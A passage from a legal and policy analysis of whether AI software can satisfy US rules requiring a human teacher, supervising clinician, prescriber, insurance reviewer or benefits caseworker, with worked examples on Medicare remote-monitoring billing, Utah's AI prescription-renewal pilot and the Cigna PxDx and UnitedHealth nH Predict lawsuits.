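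Maestro College is in a different position, because it has offered distance courses and its catalog has a section on federal aid. Its *2026-2027 Catalog* (2026) describes programs "taught by experienced professionals and educators" who give every student individual attention. The Maestro group's *About us* web page describes "a new kind of education – powered by AI". Both descriptions can be true, since a college can employ teachers and use AI. An auditor would have to examine the courses to find out who marked the work and who answered the students.

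The college's accreditor, the Council on Occupational Education (COE), acted first. It sent the college a notice of apparent deficiency on March 10, 2026, and continued the notice on March 31 and June 10. On June 10 it also ordered the college to show why it should keep its accreditation. On July 14 it decided to revoke the accreditation, subject to appeal. DEAC refers to "serious compliance deficiencies" at the college and does not connect them with AI teaching.

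COE's order also caused trouble for the university. On June 23 DEAC received a complaint alleging that Maestro Education Group was helping to move the college's distance students to the university, possibly to get around COE's order. The university categorically denied having any such plan. DEAC had also found what it considered inaccurate or misleading statements about the two schools on the group's website. The group's leadership replied on July 3, apologizing and saying it wanted to find a way to comply with DEAC's standards. By July 8 the group had put the material about the relationship between the schools behind a login. DEAC objected that the group had hidden the information without correcting it, and voted on July 9 to issue the show-cause order.

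DEAC based its order on ownership, compliance and public statements, so the AI tutor comes up only as an advertising issue, where DEAC demands evidence that the tutor can outperform traditional universities. If the university submits real data on what its students learned, DEAC will know more about the tutor than the federal definition would require a college to reveal. But the university could also meet the advertising standard by deleting the claim.

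The university had until December 1, 2026, to submit its documents, and DEAC will review them in January 2027. DEAC can then lift the order, continue it, re-evaluate the whole university or revoke its accreditation. The university remains accredited in the meantime. DEAC's *Institutions On Show Cause* still listed it after adding another school in September. DEAC had also required the university to have an agreement with another accredited institution to take over its students' education if necessary. DEAC (2026) advises students at schools under such an order to keep copies of syllabi and communications from the institution. These records could also help show whether a student ever heard from an instructor.

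So no accreditor has accepted or rejected an AI tutor as the required person in the Maestro case.

### Schools and community colleges

State law usually requires teachers in American public schools to hold a certificate, which only a person can get. The certificate shows that a teacher has the required training and has passed a background check, but not how much of the teaching they do. The certification rule alone would not prevent a school from putting a certified teacher in charge of a room where thirty children learn from software all morning.

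Charter schools, which receive public money but run themselves under a contract, often have looser rules. Unbound Academy proposed an online charter school in which pupils would spend about two hours a day on academic work with adaptive software, supported by adults it calls guides. Arizona's charter board voted four to three to approve the school in December 2024. Arizona doesn't require most charter school teachers to hold a state certificate, so the board could approve the school without interpreting the word "teacher" more broadly than usual.

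Pennsylvania, where at least three-quarters of a charter school's professional staff must be certified, rejected Unbound's application in January 2025. The state's education department objected that the AI model was untested and that Unbound had not shown how it would meet Pennsylvania's academic standards. Better evidence could answer those objections. Neither Pennsylvania nor Arizona decided whether software can be a teacher. Arizona's legislature had already removed most of the requirement that would have raised the question.

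Special education has a stricter rule. Under federal law, a team must write an individual education plan for each child with a disability, and the team must include the child's parents, a special-education teacher and usually a regular teacher. A teacher may use software to draft the plan, but the team has to be free to change it. In *Deal v. Hamilton County Board of Education* (2004), a federal appeals court ruled against a school district that had effectively settled on its approach before meeting the parents, although the parents attended and spoke. The case did not involve AI, but its reasoning would apply to a school that treats a generated plan as final and calls the meeting only to collect signatures, even if everyone the law requires attends.

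California's 2024 law AB 2370 requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a person who meets the state's minimum qualifications. An early, stronger version of the bill would have barred colleges from using AI to replace faculty in teaching students and interacting with them regularly, while allowing it as a supporting tool. The final law leaves open what the instructor has to do. If the accounting instructor put her name on the syllabus and never contacted a student, the course could satisfy AB 2370, but it would fail the federal test for student aid.

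## Can software supervise care or be the contact with a patient?

Medicare does not accept software in either role. A doctor may now supervise over live video, and a practice may bill for the time a nurse spends reading data from a device in the patient's home, but the doctor and the nurse both have to be people. In 2026, Utah did allow an AI system to renew some prescriptions under a temporary waiver.

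### From the office suite to a video link

Medicare often pays a doctor for work that someone else does. If a nurse changes a wound dressing as part of a doctor's treatment, the doctor can usually bill for it as long as the nurse works under direct supervision. RACmonitor's *Interim CMS Rule Changes Key Definition for Telehealth Billing Purposes* quotes the older definition of direct supervision, which required the doctor to be "present in the office suite and immediately available" throughout, though not in the same room.

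In March 2020 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, expanded the definition of a doctor's presence to include "virtual presence" over live audio and video (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). CMS made the change to reduce the risk of infection, and only for the duration of the public health emergency. It later extended the measure to the end of 2025 because it had heard that video supervision improved access to care and helped with staffing, according to Morgan Lewis' *Virtual direct supervision allowed for incident to Medicare billing* (2026).

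The change became permanent in two steps. CMS began with a smaller group of services. Bass, Berry & Sims' *CMS finalizes virtual direct supervision extension and rule changes* describes this group as including simple office visits that may not need a doctor. Since January 1, 2026, video has been enough for most services that require direct supervision. CMS's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary* lists the main limits. A telephone call without video doesn't count, and neither does video supervision of procedures for which Medicare's payment includes 10 or 90 days of follow-up care. Venable (2026) explains that a doctor must be on site for these procedures to step in quickly if something goes wrong.

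CMS made this change openly, by amending its regulations and publishing its reasons. But the rule on hospital diagnostic services can still mislead a reader who stops too early. The eCFR text still requires the supervisor of some tests to be "present in the office suite", and the explanation that presence includes a video link comes only in the next paragraph.

The current definition of direct supervision, quoted in Part B News' *Virtual direct supervision still an option if telehealth waivers end*, requires "the physician (or other practitioner)" to be immediately available throughout the service and able to help and give directions. Lawyers differ on how closely the supervisor has to follow the work. Venable reads it to mean that the supervisor must be able to see, hear and intervene. Bass, Berry & Sims conclude that nobody has to watch in real time, since a doctor down the corridor never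 had to. The second reading fits the text better, but it makes an attentive supervisor even harder to tell from an absent one.

Suppose an AI agent answers the nurse's video call. If it connects her to the doctor within seconds, the doctor may still be immediately available. If it answers her question about the wound itself, no practitioner has given any direction, and the practice has not met the rule. Software could also help one doctor cover many more clinics. The number of rooms in an office suite limits how many nurses a doctor can supervise there, but the definition sets no limit on how many video links a doctor can cover at once. A doctor responsible for thirty nurses in thirty towns could be a supervisor in name only, even with a working video link to each of them.

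### What counts as contact with a patient

In remote physiologic monitoring, a device such as a blood pressure cuff sends readings from a patient's home to a medical practice. Medicare has paid for this since 2019 through CPT codes, billing codes that the American Medical Association maintains. One code covers the device. Another, 99457, covers the first 20 minutes that staff spend managing the patient's treatment in a calendar month and requires "interactive communication" with the patient or a caregiver.

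CMS has changed its position on who can provide remote monitoring and on how much of the time must be live conversation. In November 2018 it said that only doctors and similar professionals could provide the service. On March 14, 2019, it issued a correction allowing clinical staff such as nurses to do the work, a change that Foley & Lardner describe as eagerly awaited by monitoring companies. In August 2020 CMS proposed that all 20 minutes required by the code be live conversation. Under that proposal, a doctor who spent 40 minutes on a patient, 19 of them on the telephone, would have earned nothing under the code. Foley & Lardner's *CMS revises 2021 remote patient monitoring rules* (2021) explains that, after the American Medical Association objected, CMS issued a correction in January 2021 accepting that time spent on care management also counts.

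Since 2026 the code has required at least one "real-time interactive communication" a month, according to AAPC, an organization for medical coders. The code sets no minimum length for that conversation, but Wireless Life Sciences' *CMS PFS 2026* (2026) warns that auditors commonly exclude brief administrative calls with no clinical substance.

CMS has defined interactive communication as a real-time conversation with "synchronous, two-way interactions", and Foley & Lardner take this to require at least live audio. But UTHealth Houston's *Remote Patient Monitoring (RPM)*, a guide for the university's coders, also accepts secure messaging. A clinic that followed this advice could bill for a month in which nobody heard the patient's voice, and written messages are especially easy to automate.

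The codes pay for the time of "clinical staff/physician/other qualified health care professional". The CPT codebook defines a clinical staff member as "a person" who works under a professional's supervision, and the professional as "an individual", so an AI voice agent does not qualify as either.

### One patient's month

Suppose a clinic uses an AI voice agent to call a 74-year-old woman with high blood pressure every week and ask about her tablets, her diet and any new symptoms. In the third week she mentions feeling dizzy when she stands up, and the agent alerts a nurse.

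| What happens | Minutes | Do the minutes count? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cuff sends readings on 22 days | None | The clinic bills the separate device code | The device code requires at least 16 days of readings |
| The AI agent makes four calls of six minutes | 24 | No | The CPT code pays for the time of staff and professionals, who must be people |
| The nurse studies the readings and the call summaries | 9 | Yes | CMS's 2021 correction includes care management |
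| The nurse calls about the dizziness | 5 | Yes, and this is the required conversation | CMS's definition of interactive communication |
| The doctor reviews the case and lowers the dose | 6 | Yes, if the clinic doesn't bill them under another code | The CPT code includes the doctor's time |

The people spent 20 minutes on her, exactly enough to bill 99457. If the agent's calls counted, the total would be 44 minutes. According to the CPT time table that the Mississippi Optometric Association reproduces, the clinic could then also bill 99458, the code for another 20 minutes.

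A month without the nurse's call is harder to judge. Staff have then spent 15 minutes on the patient, which fits code 99470, introduced in 2026 for 10 to 19 minutes. That code also requires a real-time conversation, and the patient's only conversations were with the AI. The clinic could argue that staff worked every billed minute and that the code doesn't specify who has to talk to the patient.

CMS's 2021 explanation supports the opposite reading. CMS wrote that interactive communication "contributes to the total time", in a passage quoted in mHealthIntelligence's *CMS Clarifies 2021 PFS Reimbursements for Remote Patient Monitoring*. Only people's minutes count toward that total, so a conversation that adds none of them is not the kind CMS described. This is the better reading, but it relies on commentary CMS wrote before AI agents could hold such a call. The case for excluding the agent's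 24 minutes is stronger because it follows from the wording of the code.

If a nurse listened to one of the AI's calls and joined in, that would probably solve the clinic's legal problem, but she would spend six minutes on the call and the clinic would save no labor. If she only read a summary, she would spend perhaps one minute, and Medicare would pay for only that minute. The billing code therefore gives a clinic little reason to use AI for its calls unless it wants to reach more patients than its nurses can, or is willing to make a false claim by billing Medicare for the AI's minutes as a nurse's.

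CMS is currently more worried about people who work for outside companies. Monitoring requires only general supervision, which means the doctor directs the service but need not be present or immediately available. Many practices hire a vendor whose staff do the monitoring. In 2024 the health department's inspector general found that about 43 percent of monitored patients had not received all three parts of the service (setup and education, the device, and management of their treatment). Nixon Peabody's *Medicare proposes changes to remote patient monitoring and remote therapeutic monitoring services* (2026) also reports findings that some companies made unsolicited calls to enroll patients and then had too few staff to monitor them.

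CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026), issued in July, proposed paying for monitoring only when clinical staff employed by the practice do it. It also proposed that a practitioner first see the patient face to face, in person or by video. After the industry protested, CMS postponed the end of payments for vendors' services from 2027 to January 1, 2029, according to Vaidya's *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* (2026). The fact sheet on the proposal doesn't mention AI callers. Ending payment for vendors' nurses could make AI more attractive, since a practice that loses its contractors may buy software to decide which patients its own nurses should call.

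### Utah's prescription pilot

On January 6, 2026, Utah announced a program that lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The patient answers the system's questions, and the system either renews the prescription or refers the patient to a clinician. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that no clinician has to take part in real time and that the AI may not start a patient on a new drug.

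The legal basis is a 12-month agreement between Doctronic, the state's licensing division and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). Utah's legislature openly gave that office the power to grant "limited regulatory mitigation agreements", which relax rules for a company that tests an AI product. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists two earlier agreements, one for a mental health app for teenagers and one for a tool that helps dentists with diagnosis. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, the office's director, Zach Boyd, says of the legal lines between professional roles that the department his office belongs to "draws and redraws those lines all the time".

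The state openly lets the AI's approval substitute for the professional approval it would otherwise require, but within fairly tight limits. The AI Institute for Gastroenterology's *Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* reports that the system can approve refills of 30 to 90 days for drugs the patient already takes, but not for controlled substances. Press reports at the launch put the list at about 190 common drugs and said doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI could act alone in that class.

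Reviewing 250 cases in a class is enough to catch a common fault but not a rare one. If the doctors found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would contain about 120 serious errors.

As evidence, Doctronic claimed that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The company had published a similar figure in 2025, but that study covered 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, not prescription renewals. Even for renewals, agreement would be a weak measure. If doctors approve 97 of every 100 requests, a program that approves everything will agree with them 97 percent of the time and miss all three patients who should not get the drug. A more useful measure would be how many of those patients the AI refers to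 a clinician.

On April 20, 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising safety concerns. The Utah Department of Commerce answered the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI* (2026). Mahoney and Thelen would expect a professional board to make such a change harder. But the agreement was between the company and two state offices, and the board members wrote months after it took effect.

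The pilot was still operating on May 6, when the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the AI should have to see each patient's medical record. If a man says he feels well and asks for more of his blood pressure drug, but a recent blood test shows that his kidneys are failing, an AI that relies on his answers will miss the problem. The memo weighs the advantages of having the record against the information clinicians normally have when they renew prescriptions. That comparison is fair if doctors often renew without the full record, though such a gap could also be a reason to give doctors better records.

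Reports differ on when the 12-month pilot began. If it started in October 2025, as the AI Institute for Gastroenterology reports, its original term ended in October 2026, and the AI could continue only under an extension or a new agreement.

### Changing the definition of a prescriber

A state waiver cannot suspend federal law, which allows pharmacies to dispense prescription drugs only on the order of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". Utah can argue that states decide who may prescribe, and that it has authorized the AI. But permission under a pilot agreement may not count as a license, and a pharmacist in another state may have no reason to accept it.

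Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act in January 2025. The bill would settle the federal question by amending the definition of a practitioner to include AI if the state concerned authorized it to prescribe the drug and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, cleared or authorized the technology. A bill of the same name failed to pass in the previous Congress, and this one will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

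Utah's pilot covers only renewals, but under the bill a state could also let an AI choose a patient's first drug. Congress would have to pass the bill, each state would have to make its own decision, and the FDA would have to examine the product, whereas Utah needed only an agreement with one company. The bill would have little effect on the other rules in this section, because a program that may lawfully prescribe still isn't "a person" whose minutes count under a monitoring code.

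### Laws that reserve care to people

An Illinois law of August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy and forbids them to let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate with clients as a therapist would. The ban on AI communication works as a no-substitution clause, which states that an automated system cannot meet a requirement for human contact. Therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping notes. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

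The Illinois law is weaker on treatment plans, which AI may draft if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. A therapist could approve a plan without reading it, just as a doctor could sign an insurance denial unread. The ban on AI talking with clients is easier to enforce, since an inspector can find out whether it did. But the law exempts self-help materials and peer support, so a company might offer much the same chatbot as a wellness tool and deny that it provides therapy.

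Nevada's 2025 law bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental or behavioral health care, or offering one programmed to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. The law also bars professionals from using AI to treat patients directly, but allows them to use it for administrative work that they check.

Oregon's law of the same year is much narrower. It prohibits any nonhuman entity from using nursing titles such as "registered nurse". The voice agent in the blood pressure example could make all four of its calls in Oregon as long as it did not call itself a nurse. The law reserves no tasks for people, but it helps prevent software from replacing a nurse without the patient's knowledge. If the woman knows she has been talking to a program, she can ask for a nurse or tell Medicare that no nurse called.

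### Access, safety and liability

Supporters of these uses of AI argue that the person the law requires is often unavailable. Drug Topics (2026) presented the Utah pilot as a response to severe shortages of medical providers. A patient who waits a week for a busy clinic to approve a refill may miss a week of tablets. A study that compares AI with doctors who have already opened the file doesn't measure that harm. ATA Action (2026), which lobbies for telehealth companies, similarly argues that the limits on monitoring vendors would leave rural practices with fewer ways to look after patients, who would end up in emergency departments, where care is more expensive. In July 2026 a House committee voted 39 to 0 for a bill to protect access to remote monitoring.

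The argument is strongest for routine renewals, where the task is narrow and delay is harmful. It is weaker for monitoring, because the inspector general's findings suggest that many patients who officially had access did not receive the full service. An AI agent that calls every week would be better than a vendor that never calls, but a clinic still needs someone to act when a patient reports dizziness.

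Critics also worry that a faulty rule in an AI system can repeat a mistake for every patient with the same condition until somebody notices, whereas a tired doctor may renew the wrong drug for one patient. Regular checks by doctors after the first 250 cases would help, provided they include renewals the system classified as safe.

Liability is partly about money. Doctronic told reporters at the launch that it had malpractice insurance covering the AI, so an injured patient might receive compensation. But a licensing board can also question a careless doctor and suspend her license, which protects her future patients. When the prescriber is a program, the board has no license to suspend. In Utah, the agreement gives the power to stop the AI to the same office that set up the pilot.

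## Has a doctor reviewed a claim that an algorithm marked for denial?

American health insurers usually pay only for care they consider medically necessary. They can check this before treatment (prior authorization), during a stay in a hospital or nursing home, or after the doctor sends the bill. Many states require a physician or another qualified clinician to review a denial made on medical grounds. So do the rules of Medicare Advantage, the program in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits.

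A doctor's name on a denial doesn't prove that the doctor reviewed the claim. At Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, doctors reportedly signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. A federal judge has rejected the argument that an algorithm's decision becomes a doctor's when the doctor pushes a button, but no court has yet established what Cigna's doctors did.

Former executives told ProPublica that a nurse typically screens a claim, and then a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, reviews it. Processing a refusal can cost the insurer a few hundred dollars, so paying for an inexpensive test was often cheaper than refusing it. The review requirement therefore protected patients with small claims even when no doctor saw those claims.

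### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna began using software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", more than a decade ago. A doctor's bill contains one code for the procedure and another for the patient's condition. The software checks these codes against a list of the conditions for which Cigna considers each procedure necessary. Cigna pays the claim if they match and otherwise sends it to a medical director. Former employees said directors signed off on denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

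In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One director denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken about five years of full-time work at five minutes per claim.

A 2014 Cigna presentation shows how the system saved money. Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file, and it estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would let it refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is only about $135 per refused claim, which could easily have been less than the cost of an ordinary review.

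A former official who helped conceive the program said his team thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers approved it. If so, Cigna itself reinterpreted the law. When reporters described the system to Maryland's insurance regulator, it replied that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. That reply doesn't suggest that Maryland had knowingly accepted the practice.

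The reporting began with Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. The test had found a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he needed a test to find one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The first doctor may not have looked at the case, but the second gave a reason specific to the patient and was still wrong.

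### Cigna's defense

Cigna (2023) called the media coverage inaccurate and described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. It said PxDx applies to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after the patient has received them. Cigna said it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims PxDx processes, and its medical directors review the rest. It also said that doctors in its network should not bill patients for refused services, and that a doctor can correct the diagnosis code and be paid automatically.

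The 94 percent figure is compatible with ProPublica's, since refusing 6 percent of five million claims would mean 300,000 refusals. But the approval rate doesn't measure how carefully a medical director examined a refusal. The option to resubmit also suggests that the codes mattered more than the director's judgment, because a new code can reverse the result without a new decision by a doctor.

Cigna's better argument is that some coverage questions don't need a doctor. If a plan covers a skin treatment for three conditions and the patient has a fourth, a doctor who opens the file may find nothing that affects the decision. Under Cigna's standard wording in one drug policy, medical directors are expected to exercise clinical judgment "where appropriate", and a covered code is required where coverage doesn't depend on the patient's circumstances. But the same wording calls for a review of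 each request "on its own merits". Someone also has to notice when a code is wrong or the patient is an exception.

Cigna also compares PxDx with Medicare's practice of refusing claims that lack an acceptable diagnosis code. But ProPublica reports that Medicare's automatic system rejects wrongly coded claims and doesn't refuse payment on medical grounds. The distinction matters because an insurer might avoid a physician-review rule by calling a refusal administrative. Cigna would find this hard to do with PxDx because it admitted in its answer to the lawsuit that it uses PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary, though it denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025).

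### The PxDx ruling

Six patients sued Cigna in California, alleging that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California considered that alleged promise and a state law. The law provides that "No individual, other than a licensed physician or a licensed health care professional" with the right competence, may refuse care as medically unnecessary.

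Cigna argued that it met both requirements because its doctors used PxDx to approve or deny claims. Drozd ruled that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. On the statute, he added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

Read literally, the statute restricts which individuals may refuse care. Software isn't an individual, so the restriction might not have covered an algorithm at all, which could have hurt the patients. In the federal rule on online courses, by contrast, the word "individual" keeps a chatbot from being the instructor. Drozd didn't, however, read the statute literally, and interpreted it to prevent decisions by "anyone or anything" other than a licensed professional.

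The judge was deciding whether the case could continue, so he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. But he examined evidence about three of the six patients and found that Cigna had not used PxDx on their claims. Cigna sends a separate letter after a PxDx refusal and had sent these patients none. He also dismissed all the legal claims for unpaid benefits, because the patients hadn't identified terms in their plans that covered their care. Winning the remaining legal claims could force Cigna to change its review process without establishing that it should have covered any particular test.

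A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another patient from the case on August 12, leaving two. Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed a schedule that would give them until March 2027 to argue over whether the case can proceed as a class action. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

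### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The plaintiffs in a Minnesota lawsuit, who include the estates of several patients, allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to end coverage of nursing care too early. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used the program, which compares a patient leaving the hospital with earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need care. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

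According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), federal law displaced several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims. The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's coverage documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The patients are therefore enforcing the insurer's promise of a human decision, not Medicare's rule requiring one. Patients might find it harder to sue an insurer that promised less, even though the Medicare rule would still apply.

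Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the company designed nH Predict, whether it meant the program to replace physicians, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw it. UnitedHealth must also produce records on the performance evaluations and pay of the staff who recommend how much care patients receive, but it can withhold the program's source code and data. The staff records may matter most, because STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told naviHealth employees to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. If such a target shaped the recommendation, a doctor who reviews the denial may be approving the program's prediction without seeing it.

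Elkins also cited an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to look at the documents, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the program rather than from new managers or stricter policies.

The best-known figure in the UnitedHealth case covers only refusals that patients appealed, so it doesn't show how often refusals were wrong overall. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) responds to social media posts about an AI with a "90% error rate". *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports the underlying allegation that UnitedHealth's refusals were reversed in more than 90 percent of appeals. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, patients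 appeal 50, and 45 win. If the appeals were decided correctly, 45 refusals were wrong and 5 were right, but nobody has checked the other 950. The share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 4.5 to 99.5 percent. It is probably below 90 percent, since patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal.

No court has found that nH Predict decided a patient's coverage. In its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth Group asked to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs want damages for overpaying for their plans, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). On September 1, Elkins allowed the new defense without deciding whether it was valid. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their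 experts.

### Would a five-second approval comply?

Suppose an 80-year-old woman is in a nursing home after breaking her hip. An AI system reads her records, concludes that she can go home on day 17, and drafts a letter ending her coverage. A physician at the insurer approves the letter in five seconds. Whether that is legal depends on which rule applies.

California's SB 1120 took effect in January 2025, Texas's SB 815 in September 2025, and Arizona's HB 2175 in July 2026. Medicare Advantage plans follow federal rules instead. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to health plans that employers finance themselves, because of the 1974 federal exemption that Hacker described.

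| Rule | Operative requirement | Would the approval comply? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician must decide "by reviewing and considering" the patient's history and circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation | No |
| Medicare Advantage | A refusal "must be reviewed by a physician or other appropriate health care professional", and the plan must base its decision on the individual patient | Probably not, but the insurer has an argument |
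| Texas SB 815 | The insurer's reviewers may not use an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination" | Probably not, even if the physician took an hour |
| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director must individually review the denial and use "independent medical judgment" | No, if the physician simply accepted the AI's recommendation |

SB 1120 closes the gap in California's older law by restricting the software itself. It also specifies what the clinician has to consider, and nobody can consider an 80-year-old's medical history in five seconds. It would be harder to judge whether a physician who spends three minutes on an AI-written summary meets this requirement. She may learn enough to make the decision, but she can't consider a fall last week if the summary omits it.

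The Medicare rule requires a physician to review the refusal, but it makes the plan responsible for taking account of the patient's medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024, CMS issued guidance that a plan may not end this type of care based on an algorithm's prediction alone, or use an algorithm that relies on a larger data set instead of the individual patient's records. That guidance restricts a program that compares the woman with thousands of earlier patients. It is less of an obstacle to an AI system that reads all her notes, possibly more thoroughly than a busy physician would. The insurer could then argue that its decision was individual and that a physician reviewed it. The better reading is that "reviewed" requires the physician to examine the basis for the decision, but the rule doesn't set a minimum time or specify which records the physician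 must open.

Texas, by contrast, defines an automated decision system to include systems that suggest or recommend a decision, so the AI may have "partly" made the refusal before the physician sees it. The law still permits software for administrative support. If the physician examined the records, decided to end coverage and only then asked the AI to write the letter, the insurer would have a much stronger case. An inspector would need to know whether the physician made the decision before the AI drafted the letter.

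Arizona's requirement of individual review addresses the problem described in the PxDx allegations. A director who signs fifty refusals with one click hasn't reviewed any of them individually. An insurer could require fifty separate clicks and appear to comply, but the directors would still have to use their own judgment. The larger questions are how courts distinguish judgment from a signature and whether people given an AI's recommendation tend to follow it.

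### Why the laws focus on denials

California, Texas and Arizona all allow insurers to let software approve care. The main reason is that a wrongful denial harms the patient, while the insurer pays for a wrongful approval and has the money and incentive to find the mistake. If software wrongly refuses the woman's nursing care, she may go home before she can walk safely. Requiring a physician to approve every routine request would also delay care for patients who would have received it anyway.

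Insurers have a good case for automating approvals. A patient who needs a scan gains nothing by waiting three days for a medical director to approve it. Cigna says that incomplete information is one of the most common reasons for delay, and software can spot a missing document as soon as a doctor submits a request. In June 2025 many insurers pledged through their trade association, AHIP, that by 2027 at least 80 percent of electronic prior-authorization approvals would come in real time if the doctor had supplied the necessary documents. They also promised that clinicians would continue to review requests refused on clinical grounds.

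Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that having doctors review every refusal individually would add administrative costs, and that everyone benefits when an insurer avoids paying for unnecessary care. At five minutes each, the 300,000 reported refusals would have required about 75 full-time doctors for two months. Patients might reasonably prefer lower premiums to paying for doctors to review refusals of minor tests. But legislatures that require a clinician's review have already accepted some of that cost, and an insurer can openly ask them to exempt small claims.

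Insurers may also be able to avoid a law that requires physician review only for denials. An insurer's software might approve two weeks of nursing care when the doctor asked for six, then require a new request. It might also keep requesting documents until the doctor gives up. California's law covers both practices because it prohibits software from delaying or modifying care. Software that approves the easy cases also determines which ones reach the reviewing physician, who may come to assume that every case in her queue should be denied.

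### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays providers directly, has used little prior authorization. In January 2026 CMS began a test called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private contractors use AI and other technology to screen prior authorization requests for selected services that CMS considers prone to waste or abuse, such as skin substitutes, some nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. A provider can choose not to submit a request, but the contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

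CMS has stated that licensed clinicians, "not machines", will make the final decision that a request fails to meet Medicare's requirements. A program may therefore approve a request for a nerve stimulator, but a clinician must make any decision to refuse it. The agency made this choice openly, and it requires human judgment where the patient has the most to lose. If a contractor refuses a request, the provider can resubmit it with more information or ask to discuss it with a clinician.

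The contractors' pay gives them a reason to make that decision quickly. CMS pays them a share of the spending their reviews prevent, adjusted for their performance on quality measures. Suppose a contractor receives 10 percent of the savings and refuses a $20,000 procedure. It earns $2,000 if the refusal stands, and nothing if its clinician spends half an hour on the file and finds that the patient qualifies. Cigna says that savings from PxDx go to its clients and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, but ProPublica reported that the directors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

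CMS can counter that incentive by auditing refusals and reducing the pay of contractors that perform badly. To check whether the safeguard works, CMS could have independent doctors recheck a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, and compare their findings with the time the contractor's clinician spent on each file. A fall in the number of procedures wouldn't show that the safeguard works, because good and bad refusals both prevent procedures and save money.

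## Who must decide a claim for public benefits?

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps roughly 36 million Americans buy food. Federal rules require a public employee to interview applicants and a person to decide their appeals. Software may do much of the work in between, and some states now use AI to alert employees to cases that look wrong. Britain, Australia and Germany have passed laws that explicitly let computers make some decisions on their own.

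### A SNAP claim from application to appeal

The federal government sets SNAP's main rules, and the states run the program. According to USDA's *Regulatory Basis for Interviews*, an eligibility worker must interview each applicant when they first apply, and usually at least once every 12 months after that. The worker must be one of the state's merit personnel, who are public employees hired under civil-service rules. If the state refuses or cuts someone's benefits, they can ask for a hearing.

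| Stage | Who must act | What software may do |
|---|---|---|
| Application | No particular person | Register the application and scan documents |
| Interview | A merit employee | Play a recording that explains the applicant's rights |
| Decision on eligibility | A merit employee, as the Agriculture Department reads the law | Fill in the file and point out mismatches |
| Periodic report with no changes | Nobody | Process the report |
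| Renewal | A merit employee | Prepare the case, but not approve it |
| Appeal | An impartial hearing official and a "person designated" to decide | The rule doesn't mention drafting |

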